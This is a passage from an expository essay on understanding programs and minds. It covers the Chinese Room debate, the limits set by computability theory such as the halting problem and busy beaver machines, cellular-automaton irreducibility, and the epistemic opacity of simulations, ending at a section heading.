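Even if the man understands no Chinese, it may not follow that nothing in him does. Some properties carry over from a whole to its parts. For example, if a suitcase weighs less than 20 kilograms, so does everything in it. Other properties do not, since a suitcase is not a clock but may contain one. Searle's argument works only if a lack of understanding carries over from the man to everything in him, as being under a given weight does.

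The philosopher Jack Copeland argued in 2002 that it does not. He suggested that parts of a person's mind solve complicated equations when that person catches a cricket ball, even if that person could not solve them. Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese even though he does not. Copeland found a related mistake in a version of the story in which a hall full of people simulates a brain. None of the people understands Chinese, but this doesn't entail that the simulation as a whole fails to understand it.

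Searle rejects the idea that a process inside the man understands Chinese. He thinks the only reason to accept it is that the process has the right input and output, with a program in between. But at some level of description, he says, the stomach also processes information and runs any number of programs. If the Chinese process understands, he sees no principled way to deny that stomachs, hearts and livers do too.

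Hofstadter and Dennett deny that there is any such danger. To read a conversation about restaurants into a churning stomach, someone would have to know in advance what they wanted to read, invent a code to fit it, and change the code whenever the stomach did something else. Nobody has to do this with the memorised program, because a Chinese dictionary that works for today's answers will also work for tomorrow's, including answers to new questions. David Chalmers, Ned Block and others add that a real computer must be set up so that different input would have led it through different states. This distinguishes the man's calculations from a stomach's churning, though it doesn't show that they amount to understanding.

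Searle once accepted that the worker's ignorance may not matter. The philosopher John Haugeland asked him to imagine a woman whose nerve cells can no longer signal each other. A tiny, extremely fast demon lives in her brain, and whenever one cell should signal another, the demon tickles the second cell in the right way. Her brain then works as it would if she were healthy. Searle agreed that the woman understands what she says, even though the demon need not. He said that her neurons still have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon".

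Hofstadter and Dennett took this as a concession to the systems reply, because Searle credits the woman with understanding even though the worker inside her has none. Searle answers that her brain is made of living nerve cells and the room's paper is not. He holds that brains produce understanding through their biology, much as plants carry out photosynthesis through theirs. But then his verdict in both cases depends entirely on whether the system is biological. The woman's head, like the room, contains a worker who understands nothing, so the worker's ignorance cannot show that the room lacks understanding.

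### Whose answers are they?

Suppose someone asks the memorised program, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The philosopher David Cole points out that the replies would not be Searle's, because they would not give his height or mention his breakfast, and his memories and opinions would not influence them. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. Block made a similar point by comparing the memorised case to multiple personality, with two distinct persons in one head. Searle can truthfully say in English that he understands no Chinese, but that statement is only about himself.

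Cole adds a second language to show that any mind that understands the Chinese could not be the whole system either. One program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language could express different memories and deny any knowledge of the other language. One mind cannot both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds here at all, there are two, and neither can be identical to the single man or the single system that runs them both.

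Computers routinely do something similar when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), the computer scientist John McCarthy said that he liked the memorised version because the man would be running an interpreter. The same interpreter can run a chess program and then a payroll program, and a programmer who inspects only the interpreter will find nothing about chess or payroll in it.

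Searle had considered an early form of this reply in 1980, in which the man contains an English subsystem and a Chinese subsystem that have little to do with each other. He answered that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He said the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, which is following rules written in English. He also said that the reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a Chinese mind is that the answers would fool a Chinese speaker, and he disputes that fooling people is enough for understanding.

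The complaint about begging the question is fair against anyone who says that the program *must* understand, but Cole's conclusion is only conditional. Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem begs the question in a similar way. He says that the subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, but that is what the *man* knows. If asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, the program would give a sensible answer about meat and bread. Searle may be right that there is no understanding behind the answer, but he can't establish this by describing what the man knows.

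The physicist Roger Penrose also finds the virtual mind implausible, because a person's own activity would have to produce an understanding without affecting his consciousness. Hardly anyone has had such an experience, but it is unclear how anyone could, since by hypothesis the man would feel nothing unusual.

### Does he understand the program, or Chinese, or neither?

Searle's story conflates three questions: whether the man understands the program, whether he understands Chinese, and whether running the program amounts to understanding or experience, in the man or in anything else.

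Searle says he understands the rules as well as any other native speaker of English, meaning that he can follow each one. He represents the program by memorising it, and he executes it without a mistake, but he doesn't know why the rules produce good answers to questions about restaurants. At the start he doesn't even know that they produce answers. If someone told him that he was answering questions in Chinese, he would know what the program does as a whole, but he still wouldn't know how it works or what he had just said.

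A person can also understand a language without understanding a program that uses it, or the other way round:

| Person | Understands the program? | Understands Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| The man who memorised the rules | No | No |
| A native speaker who has never seen the rules | No | Yes |
| A designer who relied on Chinese colleagues for the vocabulary | Largely | No |
| A designer who also speaks Chinese | Largely | Yes |

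None of these people's achievements settles whether the running program understands anything. If the Chinese-speaking designer memorised the rules and ran them, she would understand every answer, but her own knowledge of Chinese would explain that. If the man, who knows no Chinese, ran them, nobody in the story would understand the answers except possibly a mind that depends on the program, and his ignorance doesn't show whether such a mind exists.

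Understanding and experience may also occur separately. Thirty years after the original article, Searle said his conclusion was about consciousness as well as about whether thoughts have any subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this wider claim. Someone could hold that a program understands stories without feeling anything, or that a robot has a dog's experiences but no grasp of language.

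### Can rules about shapes produce meaning?

Searle later gave an argument that does not mention the man at all:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that their rules apply to symbols because of their shape and not their meaning.
2. Human minds have mental contents, so their thoughts are about things.
3. Formal rules are not enough by themselves to produce such contents.
4. Therefore no program is enough by itself to produce a mind.

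An electronic gate shows why the claim about formal rules is plausible. Suppose its output has a high voltage only when both its inputs do. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If high voltage stands for "false", the same gate computes "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false. The rule for the voltages doesn't determine which reading is correct, so an engineer who uses the gate has to choose one. Searle thinks that all the meaning in a computer similarly comes from the people who program and use it.

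Searle's critics reply that a running program is more than a set of formal rules. Dennett notes that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2, and takes Searle's claim to be about running programs. A running machine has physical causes and effects, and Dennett thinks reorganising these is just what could give something a mind. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument with cake recipes. Recipes are purely formal, and formal rules are not enough for crumbliness, but it doesn't follow that nobody can make a crumbly cake by carrying out a recipe.

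The parody shows that carrying out instructions can produce properties that the written instructions lack. Searle can reply that the materials matter too, since following a cake recipe with sand doesn't produce a cake, and that minds also need the right materials. He remarks that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculator does add numbers, so the rainstorm comparison supports Searle only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic.

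Other critics argue that meaning comes from a program's connections with the world. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its word for "hamburger" has a causal link to hamburgers. Searle answers by putting the man inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and he learns nothing about hamburgers. This answer has the same weakness as before, because it covers only what the man would know. Searle also points out, correctly, that anyone who asks for a robot admits that symbol matching alone is not enough, but many of his critics readily accept this.

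According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Chinese Room itself is what supports the claim about formal rules. If so, the argument can't be used to defend the Chinese Room, because anyone who doubts what the man's ignorance proves will also doubt the premise. The gate example supports the premise independently, but only for a very small device. It doesn't show whether a system with billions of interlocking symbols, most of them connected to cameras and hands, would allow a second interpretation as easily as a single gate does.

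### What his failure to notice a mind proves

The man finds no second mind among his calculations. How much this tells us depends on how likely he would be to find one if it were there. In terms of probability,

odds of a mind afterwards = odds of a mind before × (chance that he notices nothing if there is a mind ÷ chance that he notices nothing if there is none).

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a mind is present. If the man would notice nothing whether or not one was there, the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If he had a one in ten chance of noticing a mind that was there, and would never imagine one that wasn't, the fraction is 0.9 and the probability falls to about 47 per cent. His failure to notice a mind would be strong evidence against one only if he had a good chance of detecting it.

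He probably has almost no chance, because he sees only a few symbols at a time and cannot read any of them. Even visitors to Leibniz's mill, who could look around at leisure, would not have noticed it performing a multiplication. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations with binary numbers and passing the results to a neighbour. They learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes, much as Searle later would, that a machine doing the same would not be thinking. But the students' ignorance is weak support for this, because they also failed to notice the translation, which certainly took place.

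Cole imagined that each of his nerve cells is conscious and knows what it does, from receiving chemicals to squirting them at its neighbours. If the cells were told that all this activity adds up to a mind that understands English, they would find the idea absurd, and they would be wrong. This is not evidence *for* a mind in the Chinese Room. Anyone who believes in one needs other grounds, such as the quality of the room's answers or a theory of how minds arise. Searle doesn't accept the answers as evidence, and he rejects the proposed theories.

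The question matters more when the mental state is pain. In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis described a giant robot controlled by offices full of people connected by telephone. He was considering functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. If a functionalist theory of pain is true and the offices meet its requirements, the robot is in pain, even though the staff are only doing their jobs. Block asked whether the population of China would be in pain if its citizens phoned one another in the pattern of nerve cells in a brain that is in pain.

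Many readers find it incredible that a telephone network could suffer, and some take this as a reason to reject functionalism. They may be right, but the staff's reports can't support their view, because the staff would notice nothing unusual whether or not the robot was in agony. If pain matters morally wherever it occurs, an office worker who wants to know whether she is helping to cause it needs a better test than whether she has noticed any.

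The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about Searle's reliance on biology. If fluent speech shows understanding only in creatures built like us, people who met an alien that spoke fluently could not judge whether it understood until they had examined its insides.

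## What computation theory rules out

A larger memory and a wider view would help Searle's man work out what many programs do. But mathematicians have proved that no method can correctly answer certain questions for every program, regardless of the memory, speed or time available to the person or machine using it. This is different from the claim that some programs are beyond understanding, though people often confuse the two.

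### Whether a program ever stops

One of the simplest global properties of a program is whether it ever stops. The squaring program stops, because the number in box N falls by 1 each round and must reach 0. According to the halting theorem, which Turing essentially proved in 1936, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether that program will stop.

To see why, suppose someone has written such a tester. By Kleene's theorem, a program can work on its own text, so someone could also write this one, called Contrary:

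1. Run the tester on the text of Contrary.
2. If the answer is "it stops", go round in a loop for ever.
3. If the answer is "it never stops", stop.

If the tester answers "it stops", Contrary loops forever. If the tester answers "it never stops", Contrary stops. Either answer is wrong, and a tester that gives no answer has also failed. The proof doesn't depend on the tester's design or speed, so it also covers a person who follows a fixed procedure with pencil and paper.

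The theorem does not rule out determining whether a particular program stops. Each tester fails on its own version of Contrary, but a different tester may get that version right. If a program stops, anyone can in principle confirm this by running it until it does. Running a program can't show that it never stops, so that requires an argument.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result about properties of how a program's outputs depend on its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can take any program's text and always decide correctly whether that program has the property.

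Squaring is an example. Suppose someone had a tester that could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether some program P ever stops, she could write a new program, Q:

1. Run P and ignore anything it prints.
2. Square the number in box N and read out the result.

Q squares every input if P stops, but if P never stops, Q never reaches line 2 and outputs nothing. Running the squaring tester on Q would therefore show whether P stops, which no tester can do for every P. The same method works for other properties that a program with no outputs lacks, if line 2 contains a program that has the property. If a program with no outputs has the property, one tests for the property's absence instead.

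Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having more than five lines, or of a limited run, such as stopping within 1,000 steps. It also allows a tester that sometimes answers "don't know". It does not prevent anyone from understanding the squaring program, because the pebble borders prove that this particular program squares its input. A programmer who follows Dijkstra's advice and writes only programs with short summaries may never meet a case she cannot work out.

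### Forty-four bits and 47 million steps

The halting theorem might seem to matter only for contrived programs like Contrary, or for very long ones. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a competition that shows otherwise. The entrants are Turing machines, which read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one cell at a time. A machine with n states has n rules, and each rule has one entry for reading 0 and one for reading 1. The entry 1RB means "write 1, move one cell right and go to rule B". Here are two complete programs, one with five states and one with six:

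| Rule | Five-state machine reads 0 | Reads 1 | Six-state machine reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC | 1RB | 1RA |
| B | 1RC | 1RB | 0LC | 1LE |
| C | 1RD | 0LE | 1LD | 1LC |
| D | 1LA | 1LD | 1LA | 0LB |
| E | stop | 0LA | 1LF | 1RE |
| F | – | – | stop | 0RA |

Every machine starts with rule A on a tape full of 0s. The busy beaver is the n-state machine that takes the most steps before stopping, and S(n) is that number of steps. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine stops by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop.

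Some individual values can still be determined. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine in the table, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it. A contributor known only as mxdys released the finished proof in the spring of 2024, written so that a proof-checking program called Coq can verify it.

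There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, so 44 bits are enough to identify one. After setting aside duplicates and tables that differ only in unused entries, the proof had to cover 181,385,789 machines. Short programs called deciders handled nearly all of them. To show that a machine never stops, most deciders look for a set of tape arrangements that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and that contains no arrangement where the machine stops. A decider may fail to find such a set, so the halting theorem does not rule these programs out. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41×10<sup>51</sup> steps.

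A person can know that S(5) is 47,176,870 without understanding 181 million machines. A sceptic who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. She would then know the value, but not why the machine that runs for that many steps takes so long to halt.

That machine turns out to have a short summary. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, reports that the mathematician Pascal Michel proved in 1993 that its table is equivalent to a rule about one number, x, which starts at 0. Divide x by 3 and look at the remainder:

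- if it is 0, replace x with (5x + 18)/3;
- if it is 1, replace x with (5x + 22)/3;
- if it is 2, stop.

The values of x are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, the last of which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and so ends the run. A person executing the table at one step a second would need 546 days, but can do these fourteen calculations in a few minutes. The rule also shows that the length of the run is close to an accident, and no deeper reason is known for why it ends at the fifteenth value. About a third of all numbers leave a remainder of 2, so a series of this kind has roughly one chance in 290 of continuing through fourteen divisions.

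### Antihydra

The six-state machine in the table is Antihydra, and 56 bits are enough to specify it. mxdys drew attention to its odd behaviour in June 2024, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found a summary of it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the proof. A number x starts at 8 and a counter starts at 0:

- if x is even, replace it with 3x/2 and add 2 to the counter;
- if x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2 and take 1 from the counter;
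- if the counter falls below 0, stop.

The first values of x are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and the counter is at 9 when x reaches 90. The machine stops only if at some point x has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even. A child could learn the rule, but nobody knows whether the machine ever stops.

Almost everyone who has studied it expects that it does not. If odd and even values came up like heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a unit per round on average. Let p be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its present value. Half the time it does so immediately. Otherwise it first rises by 2 and must then fall three units, so

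p = ½ + ½p³.

The solution that fits is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. When the counter is at a, it has to fall a + 1 units before the machine stops, and the chance of that is p<sup>a+1</sup>. People have followed the rule for 2<sup>38</sup> rounds, about 275 billion, by which point the counter was above 137 billion. On this reckoning, the chance that the machine will ever stop is a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros before its first nonzero digit.

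This is strong evidence, but each value of x is determined by the last, not by a coin toss, and nobody has ruled out that odd values eventually dominate. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models of this type have given a 100 per cent chance of stopping to machines that provably never stop. Antihydra's rule resembles the Collatz problem, in which one halves an even number, replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, and repeats. Every starting number tried so far leads to 1, but since 1937 nobody has proved that all starting numbers do.

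At the end of October 2026, Antihydra was still unsolved. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* then listed 1,303 undecided six-state machines, or 608 if each group of equivalent machines counts once. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a computer system that had recently found summaries for some of the others. The system uses Google's Gemini model to turn records of a machine's run into a short rule, then proves in the proof checker Lean that the rule matches the machine. It succeeded with 11 previously undocumented machines, according to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. It is still unknown whether those 11 machines stop.

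People can therefore represent Antihydra completely, execute it, and explain how its table produces the rule about x. Whether they understand it still depends on what they want to explain. They can explain why the counter falls when x is odd, but they don't know whether it stays above 0, or why it would.

A person can also understand a program without being able to prove, from the usual axioms of mathematics, that it never stops. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that works through all the proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which consists of those axioms, and stops if it reaches a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that the axioms cannot prove this. It is still clear what the machine does and why it would keep running. A mathematician who adopts suitable stronger axioms can prove that it never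 stops, though she may doubt the new axioms.

Brubaker observes that the most notable five- and six-state machines studied so far all have fairly simple summaries, although some researchers had expected the longest runs to come from tangled programs with no such summary. The pattern may partly reflect how people identify long runs. One six-state machine stops after more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. Nobody could confirm such a run without a summary that skips almost all of it. A machine that ran as long but had no summary would remain on the undecided list.

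### Processes without a shortcut

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method predicts their outcome substantially faster than running them. The squaring program is reducible, since anyone can square a number without running it. Much of Antihydra's run is reducible too, because the 275 billion rounds stand for so many machine steps that the number of steps has about 97 billion digits. An enormous shortcut can therefore exist even when no one can say where the process ends.

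In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann made a related suggestion about how the brain recognises that two figures are alike, for example that both are triangles. He thought that a full account in words of everything this covers might be impossibly long, and that the simplest description of what the visual part of the brain does might then be a diagram of its connections. More generally, he suggested that a sufficiently complex automaton might be its own simplest description. Von Neumann was concerned with the length of a description, while Wolfram was concerned with the time a prediction takes. A program with no short description can still be quick to predict. For example, a program that reads out a shuffled pack of cards has no short equivalent, but anyone can predict its thirtieth output by looking at the thirtieth entry in its list.

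Wolfram based his proposal on elementary cellular automata, the simplest relatives of the Game of Life. The cells form a single row, and each is black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next colour for each of the eight possible colourings of these three cells, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some quickly settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, while others produce patterns that look random or contain shapes that move and collide.

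Matthew Cook proved, in work published in 2004, that rule 110 is universal, meaning it can run any program given the right starting row. Hence no method can decide, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Rule 110 can also run programs without losing much speed, so no method can always find the colour of a cell after t steps in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits in t and the length of the starting pattern.

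These proofs leave room for smaller shortcuts and for easy cases. Under rule 110, for example, a row of white cells stays white forever, so we can predict its future without running the rule. Wolfram's broader claims, that most complicated-looking rules are irreducible and that irreducible processes are common in nature, are conjectures based on numerical experiments. His definition of irreducibility is also loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer.

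### Predicting less than everything

The main reply to Wolfram is that people rarely want to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) looked for ways to group cells into blocks and discard most of the detail, so that the blocks follow their own rule. They call this coarse-graining. It works if running the original rule and then summarising the blocks always gives the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule.

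Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A white cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are black. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three are black.

If nine neighbouring cells are black, the middle seven will be black after one step, the middle five after two and the middle three after three. So a full block between two full blocks will still be full three steps later.

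A block cannot become full in any other way. Suppose three neighbouring cells are black after a step, and the middle one was white before it. Then exactly one of its neighbours was black before the step. That neighbour had a white cell beside it, so it turned white, which contradicts the assumption that all three cells are black afterwards. The middle cell must therefore have been black, and since it stayed black, both its neighbours were black too. They also stayed black, so the cells beyond them were black. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five, and by the same reasoning five can come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

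A block is full exactly if it and the blocks on either side were full three steps earlier. This is rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256 elementary rules, applied to blocks. We can therefore tell without running the automaton that a stretch of 100 full blocks loses one at each end every three steps and is gone after 150 steps, whatever surrounds it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, using blocks of various sizes and many ways of summarising them. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They could not tell whether they failed because of a deeper obstacle or a lack of computing power. Even when each block is summarised by one of only two colours, there are 65,534 ways to summarise blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five, so the search soon takes too long.

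The count of 240 is a poor measure of how much anyone can predict. Some of the new rules are as complicated as the old ones. Rule 128 is simple, but if each cell of the starting row is black or white at random, a given block has only one chance in 8.6 billion of being full after 15 steps. The prediction for rule 146 is then correct but gives almost no information. Also, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

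For rule 110, which is universal, the simple description in Israeli and Goldenfeld's (2006) *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* is even less informative. It predicts that no block of five cells will be white, black, white, black, white after the start, because the rule never produces that sequence. They looked for a better example and found one in a universal automaton with 14 colours. Its coarse version has four colours and never changes. It correctly records three kinds of structure that persist, but omits everything that moves or interacts.

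Their most useful description is of a fairly simple rule. Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic, in which a car moves forward whenever the space ahead is empty. If the road is divided into pairs of spaces, each pair contains zero, one or two cars, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A driver would choose this level of description too. The automaton determines which coarse descriptions are exact, and people judge which of those are worth having according to their interests.

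Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, draws a stronger conclusion from this work. He notes that a simple law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the air in a room, even though the motion of its molecules is hopelessly complicated. He infers that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. The gas law supports him for pressure. But no choice of variables gives a method that can determine, for every program run on rule 110, whether it will stop. Sornette's advice to look for a better level of description is sensible, though one doesn't always exist.

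A good description of each part can also mislead about the whole. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) assigns rules 36, 37 and 5 in turn to the cells along a row. Each rule on its own soon gives a frozen or flickering pattern. But if each white cell of rule 110 is encoded as black, white, white, and each black cell as three white cells, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of rule 110 exactly. Rule 110 can run any program, so the mixture can too. Someone who had studied only the three separate rules would have had no reason to expect this.

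### Structure for an observer with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by this measure a film of the Game of Life contains little more information than its starting pattern and Conway's rule, and the gliders add none. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that depends on how much computing an observer can do.

Their observer looks for a model of some data that runs within a fixed time limit. The best model is the one that minimises

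length of the model + length of what the model leaves unpredicted.

The length of that model is the epiplexity of the data, and the rest looks random to this observer. An observer with unlimited time would model the film by simulating every cell. An observer without enough time for this does better to learn the types of object and how they move, so for them the film contains structure that is not stated in Conway's rule.

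Epiplexity resolves the problem that the random-number generator posed for Dennett's account of patterns. On standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can tell a good generator's output from coin tosses without the secret number that started the generator. For an observer with limited time, the output therefore has close to zero epiplexity and is all noise.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on data and tracking how their errors fall. Nobody has measured it for people. A human version would need to limit working memory as well as time, because a model that a computer runs in a second may contain far more parts than a person can consider together. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure an observer can extract, and a person who has learned how gliders move may still not know why Conway's rule produces them.

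### Who is bound by which limit

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem apply to every agent that works by a fixed method, including all present and future computers. Most logicians reject Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians are an exception because their insight does not follow a program, and nobody has shown that people can always tell whether a program stops. Because the theorems apply to both people and computers, they cannot explain why a computer can handle some programs that a person cannot.

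They do not even apply to the circuit with 100 inputs, where trying every combination would work but take far too long. An obstacle of that kind would be removed if somebody found a quicker way, as Michel did for the five-state machine.

Other limits apply only to people. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 181,385,789 machines in the five-state proof would need 345 years without sleep. Thirteen processors check the whole proof in about 45 minutes. No theorem rules out that a person with a longer life and a steadier memory could check the proof too.

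Antihydra does not clearly fall under any of these limits. Its text takes six seconds to read at ten bits per second, and its rule fits in working memory. The usual axioms may be unable to settle whether it stops, but *At the Limits of Computability* calls this speculative for machines of its size. There may be a proof that a person could follow but nobody has thought of yet.

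## Open to inspection but not understood: simulations and trained networks

Anyone can inspect every step of Antihydra's run, but nobody has yet learned from them whether the machine ever stops. Scientists and engineers rely on many programs that are just as open to inspection and nearly as hard to understand, including simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrowest sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. The British Met Office's climate model HadCM3, for example, simulates the atmosphere and the ocean and lets them affect each other once per simulated day. In one application it predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, a figure nobody could check by hand.

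### When is a process opaque?

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" if that agent "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". He calls it "essentially epistemically opaque to X" exactly when "it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know" all of them.

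A program can therefore be opaque to a trainee until she reads the manual. Essential opacity doesn't go away like this, because it depends on what she is able to learn. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that both kinds of opacity come in degrees. Two people may know different amounts about the same process, and if the process is essentially opaque, there is a limit to how far a person can reduce its opacity by studying.

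Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a "mountain of computer tape" containing all the facts about the molecules, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

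Under Humphreys's definition, whether a run is opaque depends on which of its elements are relevant. If every step of a very long run of the squaring program is relevant, the run is essentially opaque to every human being. But someone who has seen the pebble borders knows the answer and the reason for it, so it seems odd to call the run opaque to her. Humphreys accepts that relevance varies, and notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

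*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) turns this into a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole climate on a given date, a scientist can know them, since there are few and she looks at them anyway. If they are as small as single additions, she can't know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) avoids the dilemma by treating a simulation as a long argument from the model's assumptions to its result. A process is then opaque to someone who can neither access all the steps of this argument nor survey them, meaning check them in the time she has. Nobody can check a whole climate model run by hand, however it is divided into steps.

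### Susan checks everything

Beisbart objects that simulations are opaque only partly because they are too long to check. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. By Durán and Formanek's definition, nothing about the simulation is opaque to her. But she may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and know every variable's value one step earlier, without grasping which of those values made it rise. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

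Susan is in the position of the reader who followed every route through Dijkstra's lift program. Beisbart distinguishes knowing why a result arose from understanding why it arose, and Susan lacks the understanding. Someone can know why HadCM3 gave 0.44 metres by knowing the starting conditions, the model's equations, and that the computer solved the equations accurately enough. Climate scientists can know all of this, although establishing the last of these takes a lot of work. On an account Beisbart takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, a person who understands why must also be able to reason about similar cases, such as roughly how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. That is extremely difficult for a model of this size, and scientists usually have to run it again to find out.

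Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that it is difficult for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He points out that the Game of Life has very simple rules, yet how its outcomes come about is very hard to understand. Under Humphreys's definition, a short run of the game is transparent, since a patient person can know every cell at every tick, so Beisbart's broader definition fits such cases better. It is also vaguer, because difficulty varies from person to person.

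### Does opacity need a limited observer?

All of these definitions refer to what a person can know or understand. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the observer's limits and would remain without them, so those limits cannot explain it.

The halting theorem suggests one way this could be true, since a better memory would not overcome it. But the theorem limits only methods that must work for every program. A single run of a climate model has a finite number of steps, and a being with enough time and memory could know them all.

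Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* describes a feature of computers that may be a better example. Someone who builds a physical model, such as a ship's hull for a water tank, chooses parts that resemble parts of the real thing. A computer models ships, clouds and stock prices with the same few basic operations, so an addition in a climate model doesn't resemble anything in the sky. People have to supply the connection at a higher level, for instance by drawing a map of the output. A larger memory would not create the missing resemblance. Greif still holds that opacity is always opacity to somebody, and that it is essential only if that person has no realistic way around it. His view is compatible with Alvarado's if opacity can have its cause in the process and its effect on a person.

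### Trusting a process nobody can survey

Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can have good reason to believe a simulation's results even if no one can check its steps. They use a version of reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In one of Goldman's examples, if a reliable espresso machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but this doesn't follow if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck. Similarly, Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

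For Durán and Formanek, four things can show that it does:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements of the real world;
- robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they all give the same result;
- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- the knowledge of experts, which they consider weak evidence by itself.

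Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons to think it is, because a simulation with a faulty random-number generator may go wrong without anyone noticing. Any test of the process must then be reliable too, and so must whatever supports the test. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer the question of where this chain ends.

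Their defence seems right about belief. People can know the value of S(5) by trusting Coq, for example. But they can trust a result without knowing why it holds, and this matters as soon as conditions change. A program's good record supports trusting it in *similar* cases, but a person who doesn't know how it works may be unable to tell which cases are similar in the ways that matter.

Understanding also matters after a failure. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares language models with aircraft. Crash investigators work backwards from flight recorders and wreckage to the cause. When a language model contributes to an accident, investigators may establish that its output was to blame but be unable to say what inside the model produced it. One commenter on his essay replied that engineers can explore strange behaviour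 by writing related test questions. Such tests can show how widespread a fault is but may not reveal its cause.

### One neuron, three inputs

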